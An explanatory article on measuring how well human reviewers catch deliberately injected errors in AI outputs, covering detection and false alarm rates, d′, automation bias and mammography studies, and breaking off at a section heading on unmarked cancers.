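# Testing human oversight of AI with injected errors in radiology, anti-money-laundering and contract review

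## What it means to test a human reviewer with injected errors

Hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI often have a trained person check its output before anyone acts on it. An injected-error test measures how well that check works. Testers put known errors (sometimes called "planted" or "seeded" errors) into some of the AI's outputs, mix these with correct ones, give the set to the reviewer and count how many errors the reviewer catches. Because the testers know where each injected error is, they can say for every item whether the reviewer should have objected.

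Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which category 2 means a benign finding and category 4 means a suspicious one that usually calls for a biopsy. Suppose an AI tool suggests category 2 for an image that belongs in category 4. The test is whether the radiologist, who sees both the image and the suggestion, overrules it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues put 27 radiologists in roughly this position. They showed a wrong category beside 12 of 40 mammograms, and even the very experienced radiologists gave the right category for fewer than half of those 12 on average.

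### What a human in the loop promises

A reviewer who has to approve each output before it takes effect is called a "human in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this role with a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the user has to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, a person has to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's responses help to train the model. A hospital or bank that points to its human in the loop is using the aviation and weapons senses together, promising that somebody will stop a harmful mistake and that somebody with authority has made the decision.

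The usual evidence for this is a record that a certain person opened and approved a certain output. That is weak evidence, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can leave almost the same record. If an AI tool is right in 98 cases out of 100, a reviewer who studies every case and catches both errors approves 98 outputs, while a colleague who clicks "approve" without reading approves 100. Their logs differ by two entries, and an auditor who does not already know which outputs were wrong cannot tell whether the second reviewer was careless or had a batch with no errors.

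Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, also note that when an organisation approves most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently, and they propose measuring the detection rate of seeded errors as one way to expose it. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Mitchell and colleagues describe one cause, "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated approval prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews a field in which analysts sift publicly available information. It calls human oversight the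 "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field, and leaves open when reviewers catch errors and when they merely approve outputs.

The reviewer looks at different material in each of the three domains. In radiology the AI tool marks suspect regions of an image or gives a probability score, and a radiologist reads the same image, decides and signs the report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance. In anti-money-laundering work a bank's monitoring system raises alerts, marking transactions or customers for investigation. An AI tool may then summarise an alert or recommend closing it, and an analyst either closes it or passes it to an investigator, who considers whether the bank should report a suspicion to the authorities.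 In contract review the tool extracts clauses, compares them with the client's standard positions and flags departures, and a lawyer checks the result before the client relies on it.

These differences affect whether the check is feasible. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, argues that oversight is workable when a narrow tool produces a score and a human judges whether it makes sense in context. When general-purpose AI does the analysis, the gain from automation lasts only if the human checks less thoroughly. A lawyer who rereads the whole contract to verify an AI summary has saved little time. The objection applies less to partial checks, since the lawyer can compare a quoted clause with its source in seconds, but partial checks will also miss some errors, and how many has to be measured.

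### The four outcomes of a review

An AI output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, so a review has four possible outcomes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the reviewer's job as a signal detection task, a model from psychology in which a person has to tell a real signal, here a sign that something is wrong with the output, from background noise. To sort reviews into the four outcomes, testers need the ground truth, the independently established right answer for each case.

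The counts below are invented. A reviewer has gone through 200 outputs, of which 40 were wrong.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output wrong | 26 (wrong output caught) | 14 (wrong output missed) | 40 |
| AI output right | 16 (right output rejected) | 144 (right output accepted) | 160 |
| Total | 42 | 158 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises as wrong:

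detection rate = 26 / (26 + 14) = 65%

The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

false alarm rate = 16 / (16 + 144) = 10%

Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, but the approval log contains only the "accepts" column, which has 158 entries, including 14 unmarked errors.

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since someone who rejected every output would score 100% on both. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. The reviewer in the table made the right call on 170 of 200 outputs, or 85%, while a person who approved everything unread would have been right on 160, or 80%. A reviewer who catches two errors in three therefore scores only five percentage points higher than one who catches none, and the gap would be even smaller if the error prevalence, the share of outputs that are wrong,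 were below the 20% assumed here.

A reviewer can also notice that an output is wrong and still fail to correct it. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right. If the reviewer supplied the correct answer for 22 of the 26 errors caught, the correction rate is 22 / 40, or 55%, ten percentage points below the detection rate. In the mammography case, the radiologist might distrust the suggested category 2 but enter category 3 where 4 was correct. Dratsch and colleagues scored whether the final category was right, so their figure for the wrongly labelled images is a correction rate, and their radiologists may have noticed more errors than they fixed.

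Gaube and colleagues give separate preconditions for monitoring and intervention, which helps explain where the losses occur. To detect an error, the reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, the reviewer needs authority, skill and enough time to intervene. An analyst may see that an alert deserves escalation but close it anyway because the queue is long. Unless the testers record detection and correction separately, they can't distinguish that analyst from one who saw nothing.

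### Commission and omission errors

Missed errors come in two forms, which Skitka defined in research on cockpit automation (*Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center). A person makes a commission error when they follow a wrong directive from the automated aid without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it.

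A radiologist who accepts the category 2 from the opening example commits a commission error. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the tool also left unmarked commits an omission error. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI made false-negative suggestions. The readers also spent less time looking at those cases.

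In a bank, an AI tool might recommend closing an alert on the basis that the incoming payments are wages, when the payer has no employees. An analyst who agrees makes a commission error. The analyst makes an omission error if the tool's case summary leaves out a run of cash deposits just below the reporting threshold and the analyst never opens the account history. In contract review, a lawyer makes a commission error by accepting the tool's statement that a contract caps the client's liability when the clause caps only the other party's. The lawyer makes an omission error by working through the tool's list of risky clauses without noticing that an automatic renewal is missing from it.

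Testers provoke commission errors by altering the AI's output or adding something false to it, and omission errors by removing something from it. A reviewer who reads only the output may still catch an alteration, because it contradicts another passage or sounds implausible. A deletion usually leaves no such trace, so the reviewer has to check the image, the transactions or the contract to find it. A reviewer who never opens the source could therefore score respectably on a test made up entirely of false statements.

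### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence supports. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance that persists despite contradictory information. The term comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it at NASA Ames in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), when flight management computers were already flying aircraft, calculating routes and diagnosing faults. In a related study of pilots who flew in "glass cockpits", which are built around electronic displays, they traced automation bias errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

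An experiment in Skitka's report has most of the features of an injected-error test. Eighty undergraduates did a computer simulation of flight tasks in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed prompt six times and gave a directive that contradicted the instruments six times. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and the instruments always accurate.

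The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The second figure is the unaided baseline, the performance of similar people on the same cases with no automated output, and it allows Skitka to attribute the extra misses to the aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student followed none. Those errors have no matching baseline because the unaided students received no directives. Radiologists can grade a mammogram with or without a suggestion, but Dratsch and colleagues did not make that comparison, as the trade journal Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the wrong gradings may reflect hard images.

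Students in the simulation rated the aid as less reliable than it was, at about 82% against a true 94%, but still followed its mistakes. Reviewers' stated doubts about an aid are therefore poor evidence that they check it carefully. The aided group still did better overall than the unaided group, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid improved responses to the many events it handled correctly and worsened responses only to the few it got wrong. The participants were students fulfilling a course requirement, so their error rates do not carry over to professionals, but the method of comparing the same events with and without the aid does.

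Reviewers can also override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much, as Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. In the table of outcomes, this undue distrust appears as false alarms. It makes results worse wherever the AI is useful, as it clearly is in some clinical tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a randomised Swedish trial with more than 105,000 participants in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from wrong AI advice comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. A radiologist who responded to automation bias by ignoring the tool would lose whatever benefit it brings. Sánchez instead proposes calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms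 a view first, treats the AI output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement.

### A working definition of effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer the most usable recent definition of human oversight: a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and that requires people to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. On either definition, a reviewer who is present, qualified and conscientious but does not improve outcomes is not providing effective oversight.

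Gaube and colleagues set out three levels of ambition for human oversight. In handover, the human takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the human also leaves good outputs alone, so that human and AI together outperform either one alone. The detection rate measures error detection, but showing synergy also requires the false alarm rate and the unaided baseline.

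Even a full set of rates doesn't measure harm, which the definition is about, because a detection rate counts all errors equally. A reviewer who caught nine trivial mistakes and missed one cancer would score 90%. Testers can partly correct for this by injecting errors that would matter in practice, or by reporting serious and minor errors separately.

An easier way to assess oversight is to check its preconditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four from earlier work: causal power (the overseer can change the outcome), epistemic access (they understand the situation), self-control (they control their own conduct) and fitting intentions (they want the right things). In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) imagine how an auditor might turn the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act into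 a checklist: the overseer has been told about automation bias, has been trained and has a stop button. The students in Skitka's study would have passed the nearest equivalent of the first item, since they knew the aid could be wrong.

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe an alternative, which is to watch overseers at work for a set period and see whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This produces direct evidence, but it requires people trained in experimental methods, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test. If a bank updates its alert model or replaces half its analysts, last year's detection rate may no longer apply.

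## How a detection rate is measured

Design choices in an injected-error test can change the detection rate by tens of percentage points. Before the test, its designers must establish the right answer for each case, prepare a set of believable errors, decide how common those errors should be, and write a briefing for the reviewers. They also need a baseline for the result, since people make mistakes even when they work without AI.

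### Preparing the cases

Testers establish the ground truth first, because if they get it wrong, they will mark good reviewers down. Breast screening has an unusually firm standard. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) counted a case as cancer if pathology had confirmed it and as healthy if two years of follow-up had found nothing. Banks have no equivalent test for a suspicious payment, and two lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is risky. Testers in those fields depend on experts agreeing on an answer, and cases on which the experts disagree are poorly suited to a test.

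The testers then choose which kinds of error to inject and how large to make them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of error. In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, which used an AI tool's own mistakes rather than injected ones, radiologists who read after the tool corrected 63% of its false marks on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21% of those on benign masses. A test using only macrocalcifications would have given three times the rate of one using only masses. It is sensible to copy the mix of mistakes that the tool makes in use or, if nobody knows that mix, to report a separate rate for each type.

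Errors also have to be plausible, because reviewers will catch an absurd one whether or not they check carefully. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study by Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. In a set of 200 examinations, the team moved 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step, so that they were wrong but believable.

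A language model can add the errors to written reports. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 add one to three clinically significant errors to each radiology report. The same model then checked whether each change was anatomically and clinically possible, and the researchers regenerated those that failed, up to five times. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports still found six implausible. The researchers were testing AI judges, but the procedure would also work for testing radiologists.

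Testers next choose the error prevalence, and a realistic one requires reviewers to check many more outputs. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer has to go through 1,500 outputs to encounter 30 errors, while at 30% prevalence 100 outputs are enough. Most testers choose a prevalence of around 30%, and Pesapane's team acknowledged that its 30% was far above what a deployed system would produce.

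### Briefing the reviewers

Reviewers behave differently depending on what they believe about the AI. Pesapane's team did not tell its radiologists that it had altered anything. Sossavi and colleagues gave theirs a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* varied the briefing. One group watched a video on the promise of medical AI, another a video on its pitfalls, and a third a video covering both, while a control group watched no video.

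Testers can also shape reviewers' trust through experience with the tool. Dratsch and colleagues showed their readers ten mammograms on which the AI's category was always right before the 40 that counted. Sánchez explains that the first ten served to establish the system's credibility. This matches working life fairly well, since a tool has usually been right many times before it is wrong. If every third output in a test is wrong from the start, reviewers may learn to distrust the tool within the first hour.

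What reviewers should be told before a test depends on its purpose. If a bank's analysts know the published error rate of their tool, the people in the test should know it too. If the testers don't want to deceive anyone, a reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that some outputs contain errors without saying which or how many. This will make some reviewers more watchful than they would be at work.

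### The AI-caused miss rate

Suppose a reviewer misses 14 of 40 wrong outputs. Part of that 35% raw miss rate may reflect hard cases and not the AI, so the testers subtract the unaided baseline, measured with the same reviewer on the same cases. If the reviewer gets 10 of the 40 wrong alone, the unaided miss rate is 25%, and the rest is attributable to the AI:

AI-caused miss rate = miss rate with the wrong AI output shown − unaided miss rate on the same cases = 35% − 25% = 10 percentage points

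Subtracting the miss rate without AI can change the conclusion drawn from a result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable both with and without AI, so their AI-caused miss rate was zero. Without the subtraction, the other 36.7% would have been wrongly attributed to the AI. Among inexperienced readers, the share rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it, an AI-caused miss rate of 40 percentage points.

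The difference is a net figure, so it can hide both gains and losses. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first without AI and later with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. Some of those changes would probably have occurred on any second reading, because radiologists do not always judge the same mammogram the same way. A third reading, again without AI, would show how many.

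People who read the same cases twice may remember them. To limit this, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues left six weeks between the two sessions, and Pesapane's team left at least a month. A gap doesn't remove the effect of order, though. If everyone reads unaided first, practice and fatigue are mixed up with the effect of the AI. Testers can avoid this by having half the reviewers start with the AI, or by randomly deciding, case by case, which version each reviewer sees.

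Sossavi and colleagues used that kind of random allocation for a different comparison, between first opinions from AI and from humans. Four second readers saw a first opinion on every case, sometimes from the AI and sometimes from one of five radiologists. This let the researchers distinguish automation bias from ordinary deference to a colleague's earlier opinion. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI.

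Some errors have no obvious baseline. For example, a doctor working without an AI draft has no invented test result to reject. The closest equivalent is how often doctors who write the document from scratch include a false result of the same kind. This is probably rare, so for invented content the raw miss rate and the AI-caused miss rate may be nearly the same.

### Scoring the answers

Testers also have to decide what counts as catching an error. In *EduPanel*, experts rated their agreement with each AI score, and the researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as a catch. By that rule, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

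*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar gap. Trainee doctors graded breast images and chose how to manage each patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong, the trainees still put many images in the right category, but in 19.4% of these correctly categorized cases they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A tester who scored only the category would have counted these cases as successes.

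Percentages with the same name may also have different denominators. Sossavi and colleagues report a "correction rate" of 19.1% when second readers knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, and 13.6% when they did not. These appear to be shares of all cases, including those with nothing to correct. Their outcome table, which treats each breast separately, contains 446 wrong first readings. The second readers corrected 213 of these, or 48%, which is the figure comparable with a correction rate as defined here.

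### Catching more errors by rejecting more

A reviewer can raise the detection rate without getting any better at the job, simply by becoming quicker to reject. Signal detection theory separates the two. In this model every output gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

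d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signals that the person reports. When the signals are wrong AI outputs, the hit rate is the detection rate. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate). A reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones rejects both equally often and has a d′ of zero. A reviewer with a detection rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 0.39 − (−1.28), or 1.67.

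The criterion c measures the reviewer's threshold and equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is positive when the reviewer wants strong evidence before rejecting an output and negative when a slight doubt is enough. The table shows one imaginary reviewer using three thresholds on 40 wrong and 160 right outputs.

| Evidence needed to reject | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | d′ | c |
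|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 35% | 2% | 14 of 40 | 3 of 160 | 1.67 | 1.22 |
| Moderate | 65% | 10% | 26 of 40 | 16 of 160 | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Slight | 87% | 30% | 35 of 40 | 48 of 160 | 1.67 | −0.31 |

The detection rate ranges from 35% to 87%, although the reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs stays the same. A reviewer who rejects outputs on slight rather than moderate evidence catches nine more errors but also rejects 32 more correct outputs. If a manager told staff to "be more careful" and the detection rate then rose by 22 points, the manager would need the false alarm rate to know whether the staff had improved.

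The results from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show why this matters in practice. Their radiologists were looking for cancers rather than AI errors, but the arithmetic is the same. With AI, the radiologists' hit rate fell from 81% to 75%, but their false alarm rate fell much further, from 33% to 14%, and d′ rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8. They found fewer cancers but were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Whether that trade was worth making depends on how many unnecessary recalls one would accept to find one more cancer, which d′ does not measure.

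There is also no single correct threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the use of AI advice in these terms and finds that a neutral attitude works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, while a readiness to accept the advice works better when the AI is more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two ways of presenting AI output can give the same accuracy while one of them shifts how much evidence users demand. Reporting c alongside d′ when comparing designs would reveal the shift.

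The formula fails when a reviewer scores 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to calculate the percentage. For a reviewer who catches all 12 errors, this gives 95.8%. The correction is harmless in a long test, but in a short one it caps d′ at a fairly low value.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

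Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a large hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms under fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last case was added, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours, in which half the cases had cancer.

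The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. This was unavoidable, because radiologists would notice if half their real patients had cancer. The threshold may not fully explain the results, since their figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, that gap could be due to chance, or the laboratory session may have sharpened attention.

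The wider literature offers strong evidence that people miss rare targets mainly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, while the change in sensitivity was 0.13 and not distinguishable from zero. The shift is probably overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. It was also larger in experiments that told participants after every item whether they had been right, which few workplaces do.

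These experiments all varied how rare the target was, and none varied how often an AI tool was wrong, so applying their result to AI review is an inference, though a natural one. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.67 who demands stronger evidence as errors become rarer could drop from a detection rate of 65% to 35% without any loss of skill. A detection rate measured with 30% of outputs wrong is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate the share of errors reviewers catch when only 1% or 2% of outputs are wrong.

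### How precise the rate is

If a reviewer catches 21 of 30 injected errors, the detection rate is 70%, but 30 is a small number and luck plays a large part. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put limits on a proportion. For a proportion p measured on n cases, with k = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

[p + k²/(2n) ± k × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/(4n²))] / (1 + k²/n)

If a reviewer catches 21 of 30 errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%. The test therefore cannot distinguish a reviewer who misses nearly half of all errors from one who misses one in six. Catching 210 of 300 gives the same rate but narrows the interval to about 65% to 75%. At a realistic error prevalence of 2%, however, a reviewer would have to check about 15,000 outputs to encounter 300 errors.

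Pooling many reviewers looks like the way out, and it does help, but less than the raw count suggests. The 27 radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues each saw 12 wrong suggestions, which makes 324 judgments. These are not 324 independent pieces of evidence, because a trusting radiologist will tend to accept several of the 12 and a suspicious one will tend to reject several. Statisticians express this with a design effect, where m is the number of judgments per reader and ρ the correlation between judgments by the same reader:

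design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Assuming ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, and the 324 judgments carry about as much information as 324 / 2.1, or 154, independent ones. Six radiologists with 54 wrong suggestions each would also produce 324 judgments, but the design effect would be 6.3 and the effective sample about 51. For a fixed number of judgments, recruiting more reviewers gives a larger effective sample than giving each reviewer more cases.

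Judgments can cluster by case as well. If all 27 radiologists saw the same 12 images, most of them could misjudge the same deceptive image. On its own, a correlation of 0.1 between judgments of the same image would give a design effect of 3.6, reducing the 324 judgments to an effective sample of 90. Sossavi and colleagues had 1,760 readings from only 220 women and four second readers, and they used statistical models that allow for both kinds of clustering. A published interval that treats every judgment as independent is almost certainly too narrow.

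### Whether injected errors stand in for real ones

Even a precise detection rate may overstate how well reviewers catch real AI errors. Real errors may be concentrated in difficult cases, where the reviewer is also likely to struggle, whereas a tester who alters outputs at random puts errors in easy and difficult cases alike. Testing on the tool's own mistakes avoids this problem, but a good tool makes few of them. The AI in the study by Sossavi and colleagues missed only eight of 95 cancers, so testers who need a hundred omissions will have to create most of them.

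Reviewers may also behave differently if they suspect a test. The six radiologists in Evans and colleagues' laboratory session knew that no patient depended on them and that their answers were being scored. In the clinic, none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, even though all had agreed to take part in the study. It must have helped that each radiologist received only about eight cases, inserted gradually, with fictitious names and histories. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use the same method for routine quality checks. Where a test cannot be concealed, the false alarm rate gives some indication of whether suspicion has affected the results, since nervous reviewers are likely to reject more correct outputs too.

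Testers can also be wrong about which errors matter. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) found this in *RadMatch* while building a set of faulty CT reports to test automatic scoring systems. A language model rewrote 100 real reports three times each and injected up to seven errors into each version, all planned as clinically significant. Two radiologists who had not seen the plan then compared each version with the original and recorded what was wrong and whether it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

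The radiologists logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% significant. They rated 71% of the hallucinations (findings with no basis in the original report) insignificant. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. In 32 readings of reports with no injected errors, the radiologists recorded just three errors, none of them significant, so they were not logging faults indiscriminately. But they agreed much less about which errors were significant (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about how many errors there were (0.69).

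A tester who plans only serious errors may end up with many harmless ones, and a reviewer who knowingly let a harmless addition stand would lose marks for sound judgment. Testers can avoid this by having several experts grade every injected error before the test, without knowing what the designer intended, and calculating the main detection rate only on errors the experts agree are serious. Based on the evidence from Corbière and colleagues, testers who do this should expect to discard many of the errors they prepared.

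## Radiologists reading images with wrong AI findings

In most experiments of this kind, radiologists did worse on the images the AI got wrong. How much worse they did depended on whether the AI suggested the wrong grade for an image, left a cancer unmarked or marked something harmless.

### Wrong grades on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI in their experiment, but the 27 radiologists believed they were using a newly developed product, as Sánchez points out. Of the 40 suggestions that counted, 12 (30%) were wrong. The table shows each group's results and average experience of reading mammograms. The experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

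| Group | Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct grade when the AI was right | Correct grade when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The average reader in the first group correctly graded two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the average reader in the last group correctly graded five or six.

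The middle group's label overstates its experience. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the group's average experience as 5.4 years, but that must refer to radiology in general, since these readers had spent only about a year on mammograms. So 22 of the 27 radiologists were fairly new to the task, and the finding about the most experienced radiologists is based on five people. Those five had similar scores, though, and the spread implies that the average for such readers on these images is between 34% and 57%, still far below the 82% the five achieved when the AI was right.

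A radiologist who assigns the wrong BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) category has not necessarily missed a cancer. The system has five categories besides 2 (benign) and 4 (suspicious). Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images before deciding, 1 means that there is nothing to report, 3 means that a finding is probably benign but needs another look after about six months, 5 means that a finding is almost certainly cancer, and 6 means that a biopsy has already proved cancer. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, a category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis.

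Dratsch and colleagues counted a grade as correct only if it matched the correct category exactly. Entering 1 instead of 2 counts as an error, although the woman returns to routine screening either way. Entering 5 instead of 4 is also an error, although she has a biopsy either way. Entering 2 instead of 4 could leave a cancer untreated until the next screening round. Because the errors include harmless ones as well as dangerous ones, the 19.8% accuracy does not mean that inexperienced radiologists missed four cancers in five.

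Some of the errors would have led to too much care, likely an unnecessary scan or biopsy. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Their average bias towards such suggestions was 4.0 on the researchers' measure, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for the most experienced.

Because the experiment had no unaided round, the gap between 80% and 20% may also exaggerate the AI's effect. If the inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the AI-caused miss rate was about 40 percentage points, and if they would have graded only 40% correctly, it was about 20. Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity because it compares the same readers with right and wrong suggestions. The comparison does seem to show that the AI had an effect, since harder images are unlikely to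 explain a gap of 60 points in one group and 57 in another, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

Deferring to the AI may even have been sensible for the newest readers, who rated their own grading skill at a median of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10. The AI was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, including the first ten, and someone with five months' experience would have struggled to notice when it began making mistakes. Still, a hospital that relied on these readers to catch the AI's errors would get little protection.

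Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan ran a similar test that included a round without AI. Six breast radiologists, two each of low, medium and high experience, read the same 200 mammography examinations three times, first alone, then with the AI's suggested categories, and then with the categories plus heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Half of the examinations showed cancer. The team altered 60 of the AI's suggestions. In half of the readings with an altered suggestion, the radiologist saw the AI's category first, and in the other half they made an initial assessment before seeing it.

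Radiologists who saw the AI's wrong category first followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope. Those who made their own assessment first switched from a correct category to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The second figure is better evidence that the AI caused the error, because the radiologist had just read the same image correctly. The 180 readings probably include some in which the first assessment was already wrong, so the share of correct assessments that radiologists abandoned is probably higher than 33.9%.

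Sánchez and Pesapane both recommend a popular safeguard, which is for radiologists to form an opinion before they look at the AI's. The two error rates were nearly the same, which is discouraging for that safeguard, but they are not strictly comparable. The 36.1% may include readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway, while the 33.9% covers only changes from right to wrong.

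With the heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the heatmap round seems to have come last for everyone, so the radiologists had already read each examination twice, and practice may explain part of the improvement. The team's statistical model also suggests a smaller benefit than the raw counts do. For the readings that began with the AI's category, its adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 would correspond to a fall from 36% to about 24%, not 18%.

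The Milan radiologists in Pesapane's study followed about a third of the wrong suggestions, while Dratsch's readers gave a wrong grade to about 73% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because Dratsch's figure also counts any wrong grades that differed from the AI's. The readers also differed, since Pesapane's were breast radiologists and most of Dratsch's had read mammograms for about a year or less.

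### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

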